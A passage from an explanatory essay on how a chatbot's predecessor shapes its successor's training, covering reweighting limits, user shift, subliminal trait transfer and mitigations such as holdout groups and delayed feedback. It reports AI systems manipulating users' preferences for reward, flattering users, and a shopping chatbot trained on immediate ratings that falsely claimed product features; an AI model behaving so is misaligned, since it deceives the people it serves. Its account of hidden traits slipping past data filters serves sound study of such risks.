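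Reweighting can also be unreliable when the data have gaps within particular groups. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated patients who rarely went untreated when their health was poor. Even slight shortages of untreated patients could make history-weighted estimates unstable, and capping the weights tightly could add bias. A chatbot that nearly always agrees with upset users would leave a similar gap in its log.

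### When everyone has used the same model

Weighting whole histories also requires full support, meaning that every behavior being compared must have some chance of occurring in every situation. If the predecessor used the same warm tone in every reply, the log contains no history without that tone for the method to weight. Robins and colleagues give the example of factory workers who are off sick and therefore can't be exposed to a chemical at work. They advise against the method whenever everyone in some situation is certain to get the same treatment.

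A developer might instead compare heavy users with light ones, but people choose how much they use a chatbot. Someone who dislikes flattery may use a flattering chatbot less from the start, so heavy users could like flattery more than light users even if the model had never changed anyone. Robins and colleagues note that no method can correct for such unmeasured causes without strong extra assumptions.

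If the company followed the same people over time, it wouldn't mistake differences between users for changes in their tastes. It might find, for example, that their approval of candid replies fell from 70% to 50% during the year. But it still wouldn't know what they would have thought after a year with another model, since news, work or a rival chatbot could also have changed their tastes. To find out, it would need to compare them with a group of similar people whom it had randomly assigned to a different model.

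### When users influence one another

Weighting histories also assumes that a person's reactions depend only on their own history. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Suppose that, of the 20-point fall in approval of candid replies, 12 points come from people's own use of the model and 8 from friends and colleagues who have also come to expect agreement. Someone who received mostly candid advice would still be influenced by those friends and colleagues, and would approve of 62% of candid replies. Even a perfect comparison of individual histories would find an effect of 12 points and miss the other 8.

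A related problem arises in recommender systems, where people rate items differently after reading other people's opinions (Xiao, Chen and Wang, 2023, *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders*). These opinions can be a hidden factor that skews the reweighted results, and a company can't rule that out from its log.

Training data can spread influence between users too. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) considers a video site that tests a new ranking rule on some of its users. If the new rule favours long videos, the site collects more data about long videos. It then trains one prediction model on data from all its users, so the new rule also changes what the other users see.

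Si's solution is to train a second model to estimate how likely each record is to have come from each group, and to use these estimates as weights. With accurate weights, each group's version can learn from the data it would have produced on its own. This works because the site knows which group every user belongs to, whereas a chatbot company has no comparable record of who talked to whom about candour.

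### When dissatisfied users have left

The people who remain can make it look as though tastes have changed when they haven't. Suppose 500 frank users approve of 90% of candid replies and 40% of agreeable ones, while 500 gentle users approve of 50% and 80%. Together they approve of 70% of candid replies and 60% of agreeable ones, as in the original advice case. If 400 of the frank users leave, the figures change as follows:

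| | Candid replies | Agreeable replies |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 original users | 70% | 60% |
| The 600 who stay | 57% | 73% |
| The 600 who stay, with each frank user counted five times | 70% | 60% |

Reweighting for exposure would recover the middle row, which looks much like the result of user shift. The last row shows a remedy that Robins and colleagues use for patients who drop out of a study. They treat staying in the study as another treatment and divide by its probability. In this example, that probability is one in five for frank users.

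Reweighting works only if the log contains something that identifies frank users, such as their early ratings. If all of them leave, or if they leave because of a taste they never revealed, reweighting cannot recover the original figures. The tastes of those who stay may also change. The five-fold weight would then multiply the reactions of frank users who had come to tolerate agreement, and these might be a very poor guide to the reactions of those who left.

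### Which preferences should count

Even if a company could estimate both its users' current tastes and the tastes they would otherwise have had, it would still have to decide which to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this decision. Reinforcement learning normally scores everything an AI does with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on a person's "cognitive state" (including their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI can change. The same person may then rank the AI's actions differently in different states.

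In one example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would score this material at −100 before he is converted, and he scores it at +100 each time afterwards. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, its total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third. The AI therefore gets the highest total by converting him, although he didn't want this beforehand.

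The advice case can work the same way. Suppose a candid model would keep its 70% approval indefinitely, while an agreeable model's approval starts at 60%, rises steadily to 75% over a year and stays there. The agreeable model's approval rate passes the candid model's after eight months, and its total approvals do so after 18 months. A developer maximising total approvals would therefore choose the candid model over a one-year period but the agreeable model over two years.

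A longer view can also discourage bad influence. Clickbait attracts clicks today but costs trust later, and only a system that looks far enough ahead will take that cost into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the time horizon can't guarantee the removal of every incentive to influence people. They compare eight possible objectives, including these six:

| Preferences that count | Choice in the advice case | Main problem |
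|---|---|---|
| Those people had at the start | Candour | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those they have when they get each reply | Agreement, over a long enough period | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | Agreement, if their tastes have shifted | Ignores what they wanted before the AI changed them |
| Those they would have had without the AI | Not known from the log | Gives up improvements that the AI could bring |
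| Those judged to be correct, such as what people would want on reflection | Depends on the judgement | Someone has to make that judgement |
| All of these people's possible preferences at once | Possibly neither | May permit the AI to do nothing |

Using people's initial preferences to protect them from influence can lock in whatever state they happen to be in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would do best by keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a patient, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned them.

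For a successor model, "the start" is usually when the developer collected the feedback, and the predecessor had already affected people by then. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because a person whose preferences are locked in may ask for more of the same. In the advice case, users' feedback in the reweighted log likewise favors more of the same.

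Training on people's current or later preferences causes the opposite problem. Training recommender systems to maximise engagement is much like optimising for people's reactions at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare standard training on human feedback to optimising for final preferences, because people judge a reply after reading it. A model can then gain approval by persuading or flattering them.

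The preferences that people would have had without the AI come closest to what a developer needs to remove user shift, but the log doesn't contain them because they belong to a history that didn't happen. The log doesn't provide the "correct" preferences either, although a company could ask people to reflect before they give feedback.

The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well off, by their own standards, as without the AI. Among the actions that pass this test, the AI chooses one that no alternative improves on for every version. In Bob's case, the only acceptable action is to leave him alone, and a company that followed this rule strictly would often have no product.

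### Influence worth keeping

Some people would object to removing all user shift, because people learn from AI models. Carroll and colleagues mention tutoring and therapy, where the aim may be to change the person. They also observe that changing the story attached to the same mathematics can make an objectionable influence seem desirable.

In an invented example, new students using an AI statistics tutor approve of 80% of replies that give only an answer and 50% of replies that explain the uncertainty. A year later, they approve of 55% of the answer-only replies and 75% of the explanations, because they have learned why the uncertainty matters. A developer who reweighted the data to restore the original approval rates would train the next tutor to suit students who had not learned this.

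This reply is right about the goal, but the students' ratings changed in much the same way as the ratings from the advice model's users. To tell learning from manipulation, a developer needs evidence other than the ratings. An exam could show whether the students understand statistics better. For the advice model, the developer could check whether the plans it endorsed turned out well. Asking users is less reliable, since people in the sycophancy experiments often described a flattering model as objective.

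For matters of taste, such as how warm a chatbot should sound, there may be no outcome to check. The company then has to decide whose preferences to serve, and it can't settle that with statistical methods.

### Traits hidden in copied text

Reweighting also doesn't change the wording of replies, so a new model trained on its predecessor's replies can still pick up its habits. Developers can filter out the habits they can see, as OpenAI did with frequent mentions of goblins. But research on "subliminal learning" shows that a trait can sometimes pass from one model to another through data that contains no visible sign of it.

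*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists without mentioning cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, in some cases it names cats much more often than before fine-tuning.

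*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning in the original experiments required the two models to share a base model or be closely matched in behaviour. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from it, as measured by the teacher's own training objective. So a student can pick up a preference for cats from numbers its teacher generated, because training on them adjusts the same internal weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with somewhat larger effects for some animals.

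Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Many researchers fine-tune models with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In these experiments, the effect was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

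Later work weakens the claim that the effect is only a product of LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it in the small model Pythia-160M even when all the weights were trained. The paper also found the effect, usually much weaker, between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. The table shows students' gains in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal, compared with a control group trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

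| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size of Pythia model | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

These results cover many combinations of training settings, most of which produced no clear transfer between different models. This may help explain why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between larger Qwen and OLMo models. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored dogs named dogs in 5.2% of answers, down from 10.1% before training.

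Tang and colleagues also tested which features of the numbers carried the preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A filter that checks each answer separately can't detect a signal that lies partly in how often numbers appear across the whole collection.

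A hidden trait can also last for many generations. Vo and colleagues trained Qwen models to favor owls, then passed only numbers from each model to the next. Every new model started from a fresh copy of Qwen, much as Meta starts each version of its AI characters from the same public model. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and models ten generations later in 21.1%. The original Qwen model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

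When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same general direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. Adding this difference to the original model's activity made that model mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested a successor only in an unfamiliar setting could wrongly conclude that an inherited trait was gone. The researchers studied three chains with one harmless trait and chose two of them because the filter had kept most of their data, so other traits may fade faster.

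*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on their predecessors' ordinary text instead of numbers. Traits mostly faded or stayed the same over successive rounds. They grew reliably only when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own outputs, and this growth disappeared when each round began from a fresh model. Starting each successor from a fresh model therefore seems a useful precaution, although Vo's experiment shows it doesn't remove every trace.

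Having the successor write its own text, as Jin and colleagues did, removes the predecessor's wording, but this may not be enough if the predecessor still guides the training. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, students wrote all the training text themselves and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. The teacher's preference still passed to them, and a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

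A model can also pass on a trait by helping to select data that it didn't write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started with existing pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers measured how much more a model favoured the preferred reply in each pair when told to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and used these scores to choose which pairs to keep. Training on the selected pairs made five models more sycophantic than training on a random selection, including four unrelated to the model that scored the pairs. So a developer who uses the predecessor to clean a log could add some of its influence back. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary filtering would do this by accident, because the researchers chose the pairs to have this effect.

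## What else could limit inherited influence?

Even if a company can't remove a predecessor's influence from a log it has already collected, it can change how it collects the next log, whose judgement it trains on, and how far each model may differ from the last. Most of these measures affect only some of the four routes of influence: which replies users see, imitation of the predecessor's text, lasting changes in users, and changes in which users stay.

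### Giving users more varied replies

The simplest measure is to make the predecessor give some replies that it would otherwise rarely or never choose. The invented advice model never asks people what they are hoping for. If the company made it do so in a random 2% of conversations, a log of 100,000 conversations would contain about 2,000 such replies. That is enough to estimate their approval rate to within about two percentage points. If users approved of 40% of them, compared with 61% of the usual replies, overall approval would fall by 0.4 percentage points while the experiment ran.

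Choosing partly at random reduces exposure bias, as Jadidinejad and colleagues found with news recommenders. To limit the loss of performance, they suggest Thompson sampling, which picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

Raising a chatbot's temperature may change its wording but not its advice, so the company would have to choose which kinds of reply to try. It would not want to try dangerous ones, so its logs would still lack them.

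### Keeping some users on a different model

To learn how people change when a model agrees with them for a year, a company has to randomise people instead of replies and keep each person on the same model for months. The people it keeps on a different or older model are a holdout group.

Google has used long experiments of this kind to measure how ads change the people who see them (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). If one group sees more ads than another for three months, the difference in their clicks combines the immediate effect of having more ads on the page with any change in people's willingness to click. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system. The team found it basically impossible to separate the two by modelling.

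After the experiment, the researchers showed both groups the same ads for a period, so any remaining difference had to come from what people had seen before. They had also treated both groups identically for a period before the experiment to check that the groups started out alike.

That comparison gives a result only at the end, so the team added a second one. Each day they picked a new random set of browsers from a large pool that normally saw the usual ads, and showed them the experimental ads for that day. They then compared these browsers with the ones that had shown the experimental ads all along, to measure how much people had changed by that point. Across ten changes to the ad system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along curves with a common rate.

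A chatbot company could copy this design. Suppose one group has used an agreeable model for three months, and each day the company gives the same model temporarily to a few hundred people who normally use a candid one. If the temporary users approve of 68% of its candid replies and the long-term group approves of 55%, the 13-point gap is an estimate of user shift. The company would have to switch off the chatbot's memory for the comparison, or the same model would respond differently to the two groups. The temporary users might also react to the model's novelty, but this effect would shrink if both groups used the same model for longer.

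In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) traced changes in how often people clicked on ads to the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Google therefore halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages, and the team reports that this benefited both users and the business. Clicking on ads is a much narrower habit than a taste for candour, but the study shows that a company can measure how its product changes people and act on the result.

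Some companies already keep such groups for other reasons. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a holdout group of Facebook users who see none of the changes the company is testing. Facebook uses the group to measure the combined long-term effect of those changes.

A holdout group limits inherited influence only if the company uses the results. The company could train its reward model on the holdout group's ratings, or adjust other users' ratings by the estimated shift. It could also track who leaves each group to learn which users the main model drives away. However, people held on an older chatbot have adapted to that chatbot, so the comparison shows only the difference between the two models' effects.

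People in a holdout group miss any improvements in the new model, which is the usual objection to having one. This matters if the new model is better at, say, medical questions, and the company should give important safety fixes to everyone. But nobody knows in advance whether an update is an improvement. People held back from the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, would have avoided a few days of flattery. The group can also be small. With approval near 60%, about 9,400 people in each group, each rating one reply, would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points. For a chatbot with 100 million users, that is roughly one user in 10,000 per group. The company could ask for volunteers and assign them at random to the old or new model. Letting people choose to keep the old model would not work, because those who chose it would be the ones who liked it.

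Following people for months also reduces their privacy, though less than it may seem, because a company can measure changes in whole groups, as Google's team did, rather than in individuals. The company needs to record which group each account belongs to and how the group's members rated replies, but not what they wrote. The statistical alternative, weighting whole histories, requires a record of every reply each person received and the circumstances that led to it.

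### Keeping each group's training data separate

An ordinary A/B test can hide inheritance if both groups' conversations go into the same training set. Suppose 90% of users get a model that is agreeable 90% of the time, and the rest get one that is agreeable 50% of the time. In the combined log, 86% of replies are agreeable. Two successors that imitate this log will both be agreeable 86% of the time, and the company will conclude that the choice of predecessor made no difference. If each successor had been trained on a separate log, one would have been agreeable 90% of the time and the other 50%.

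In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias, because each system learns from data its competitor produced. In their simulations, one recommender often benefited from another's exploration. In the worst cases, an ordinary A/B test overstated how often people took up a recommender's suggestions by nearly a factor of ten.

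They also found signs of the problem in a real test, where a global recommender system promoted recently published material in some countries. In the other countries, people watched more of the recent material if their viewing habits overlapped more with those in the test countries. This is consistent with the system learning from one set of countries what to recommend in the other, although they could not rule out every other cause of the correlation.

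The bias can also protect an established model from being replaced. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that changes to the ranking system at Roblox, a gaming platform, showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. A new thumbnail design showed no significant effect until everyone had it. That later effect may have come from creators improving their thumbnails after the launch, and the paper gives no figures. But if a new chatbot has to learn from its predecessor's log during the test, the predecessor can influence which successor the company releases as well as how that successor behaves.

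The direct remedy is to train each model only on its own group's data. This gives each model less to learn from, which may hurt one model more than the other. Brennan and colleagues note that making the two groups the same size reduces this problem, while everyone else stays on the usual model and is left out of the comparison. Keeping the data fully separate is often infeasible, according to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025). Companies can also assign whole countries, or other clusters of similar people, to one model. For a chatbot, this would keep more friends and colleagues in the same group, so the test would capture more of the influence that spreads between them.

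A middle option is to borrow only some of the other group's data. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAFF* on a system that bids for advertising space. In a simulation, they kept the other model's records only where the new model would have chosen the same ad, which was 22% of them. This brought the new model closer to one trained entirely on its own data than pooling all the data or sharing none did.

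They then tried several versions in live auctions. The new model handled all the traffic for two days, which produced a reference version free of the other model's data. After two days of mixed traffic, they trained four more versions and compared all five for three days.

| Data from the other model | Cost per click | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None in the log (the reference) | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
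| All of it | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Discarded | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Only where the new model would have bid at least as much | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |
| Only where ads and bids were fairly similar | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 |

The aim was to match the reference, so a lower cost does not mean a better result. The filters came closer to the reference, but the test covered one advertiser and the intervals overlap heavily. The test's design is more useful here than its results, because it compares models that differ only in whose data they learned from. The filter would not reduce inheritance, because it recovers what a model would have learned from its own log, including the model's influence on that log.

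### Asking people who don't use the model

Because the predecessor affects users' ratings, a company could instead ask outside raters to judge several models' replies to a fresh set of requests, including kinds of replies the predecessor never gave. This avoids exposure bias, user shift and the loss of dissatisfied users if the raters haven't spent years with a similar chatbot. People without that experience are becoming scarce, and they may differ from users in other ways.

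Data from new users' first days is an easier substitute, since these users have barely adapted to the model and few have left. But this data reflects first impressions, which can fade. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, warm chatbots lost much of their early appeal within four weeks.

Raters may also pass the work to an AI model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The paper also cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of such workers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% admitted to using them for open-ended questions.

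People hired to train AI companies' models also use AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for doing this.

If raters consult the predecessor, its preferences re-enter the training data through their ratings. Suppose outsiders prefer the candid reply in 60% of comparisons, but a third of the ratings come from the predecessor, which picks the agreeable reply 80% of the time. The candid reply then wins only 47% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to favor the agreeable one.

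The surveys cover written answers, so they don't show how many people use AI for simple ratings. Choosing between two replies takes less effort than writing, so people have less reason to use AI, but AI use is also harder to detect. The researchers who noticed it relied mostly on writing style and suspiciously fast answers, and a click leaves no writing to examine. Supervised sessions would be more reliable but cost more.

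Outsiders also know less than the user about what the user needed. Showing them the real conversation helps, but it reintroduces the predecessor's earlier replies and exposes private matters to strangers, as Cox found with the ChatGPT conversations that contractors read. Showing them only volunteers' requests, without the rest of the conversation, would avoid both problems but leave out context that a good answer may depend on.

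### Choosing which model the successor stays close to

The usual penalty in reinforcement learning for moving away from a reference model can preserve a predecessor's leaning or reduce it, depending on the reference. For a choice between agreeable and candid replies, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

new odds of agreement = reference model's odds × e^((reward for agreement − reward for candour) / κ)

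where κ is the strength of the penalty. The reference model's leaning therefore multiplies directly into the successor's. Suppose candid replies earn one point more than agreeable ones and κ is 1. The table shows the share of agreeable replies with three choices of reference.

| Reference model | First successor | Second successor | Third successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original predecessor, every time | 77% | 77% | 77% |
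| The model released just before | 77% | 55% | 31% |
| A neutral model, agreeable half the time | 27% | 27% | 27% |

All of these successors learn from the same reward, which favours candour. A company that always uses the original predecessor as its reference will permanently preserve much of that predecessor's leaning. A neutral reference reduces influence from every route. So does the penalty on large predictions that Hardt studied, which pulls predictions towards zero rather than towards an earlier model.

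A neutral reference also holds back what the predecessor did well, so each successor has to learn it again. Developers have a reason to use the latest model as the reference instead, because Ackermann and colleagues raised their scores by moving the reference forward during training. A neutral model may also be hard to find, because even one never trained on data from the company's users may have been trained on web text written by other chatbots.

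### Penalising changes in users' preferences

A company could also try to stop a model from changing its users, so that its successor has less to inherit. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what people saw and chose. The model learned to predict how their preferences would develop under an unreleased recommender.

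To decide which changes to penalise, they needed a baseline. They used two: the preferences people started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random items. The new recommender then had to choose items that people would value by both of these standards as well as by their current preferences. In a simulation, this gave the following scores:

| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Trained for long-term engagement | Trained with the penalty |
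|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender made people want what it showed them, although they would have seen no value in it at the start. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on predicted users. The predictions overestimated the manipulative recommender's total (8.91, against a true total of 6.33) but still ranked it below the penalised one.

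The simulated users had preferences that a recommender could easily exploit, so the experiment can't show how much real users would benefit. The method also needs data from varied recommenders to predict the effect of a new one. If everyone has used the same chatbot, the log won't have that variety. Random recommendations also have no obvious chatbot equivalent, since random text would be useless. A mixture of replies from several models might work instead.

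The penalty works best if a company applies it from the first model onwards, because a successor's users start with the preferences its predecessor left behind. The penalty would also discourage useful learning, which Carroll and colleagues accept. They intend their baselines to mark changes that are probably safe, and they know that the penalty will also apply to some harmless ones.

### Waiting until people know the result

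Someone who has just received encouraging advice may rate it highly but regret it a month later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated shoppers who asked a chatbot about products, decided what to buy and then learned whether the product had the features they needed. They trained one chatbot on ratings given before the shoppers learned this and another on ratings given afterward.

They then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. "Benefit" in the table is −1 for a product that didn't meet the shopper's needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price.

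| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots. The first had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, which pleased people until they found out the claims were false.

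Asking users for feedback later weakens the influence of a predecessor that has made them too optimistic or too trusting, because seeing how the advice turned out corrects them. It does less to change their tastes. If users have come to find candour rude after a year with a model that agreed with them, they may still find it rude after candid advice proves sound. Later feedback also doesn't reduce exposure bias or imitation, and it misses dissatisfied users who leave before the company asks.

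It's easy to check whether a product has a feature, but it may take years to learn whether quitting a job was wise, and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a language model simulate the outcome without seeing what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading people. But if the predecessor ran the simulation, the successor could inherit its assumptions about how things turn out.

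### Using complaints only to find faults

The most drastic option is to stop rewarding models for pleasing users. Staff would still read complaints, reproduce each fault and add a test for it, but they would choose the fix without using ratings as a reward. A thumbs-down would lead staff to investigate, but it would not directly make any reply more or less likely.

This would remove the direct pressure that helped make GPT-4o flatter people. Some influence would remain, because people can complain only about what the predecessor did, and they compare any new model with the one they are used to, as many did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Users would not complain about faults they enjoy, so the company would need its own tests for flattery. An automatic filter is not enough, because harmful behaviour still got past the one Williams and colleagues used.

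The main objection is that ratings contain real information. Users know whether an answer solved their problem, and often nobody else does. Jin and colleagues and Cursor both improved their models by learning from users' reactions. Developers who ignored all this feedback might replace the users' biases with their own.

A reasonable compromise is to use only some user reactions as rewards. Edits that programmers keep are a fairly safe reward, although programmers can also get used to a model's style. A heart on a piece of personal advice reflects how the reply felt more than how good the advice was, so the company could rely on outside raters or later outcomes instead.

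### What companies would need to record and publish

To study inheritance, a company needs to record which version and settings produced each reply, which experimental group the user was in, and which models they had used before. For each successor, it also needs to record which logs the model learned from, how much weight users' reactions had in training, and which model was the reference. Hardt's method of estimating feedback from three successive models requires the same records.

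Outsiders could estimate user shift without seeing the conversations, by comparing approval rates for the same replies across groups of users who had earlier been randomly assigned to different models. To let researchers study the other routes, a company could give them access to two successors trained the same way but on different predecessors' logs.

Published accounts from Meta, OpenAI and Cursor provide some of the evidence, as do the WildChat conversations. None of these sources compares successors trained on different predecessors' logs or breaks down users' ratings by the model they had used before. Companies may have such results internally, since those that run long A/B tests could calculate the ratings breakdown from records they already hold.

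### Which routes each measure affects

In the table, "measures" means that a company can detect the influence but must do something else to reduce it.

| Measure | Replies users see | Imitation | Changes in users | Who stays | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied replies | Reduces | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Some worse replies |
| Long-term holdout group | No effect | No effect | Measures | Measures | Delayed improvements |
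| Separate training data for each group | Measures | Measures | Measures, in long tests | Measures, in long tests | Less data for each model |
| Outside raters | Reduces, if they see new kinds of reply | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Expense, and raters who use AI |
| Penalty towards a neutral model | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Loses some improvements |
| Penalty towards the predecessor | Preserves | Preserves | Preserves | Preserves | Slower correction of faults |
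| Penalty on preference change | No effect | No effect | Reduces future changes | No effect | Less engagement and less learning |
| Feedback after the result | No effect | No effect | Reduces false optimism, not changed tastes | No effect | Long waits or simulated outcomes |
| Complaints used only to find faults | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Loses information about what users want |
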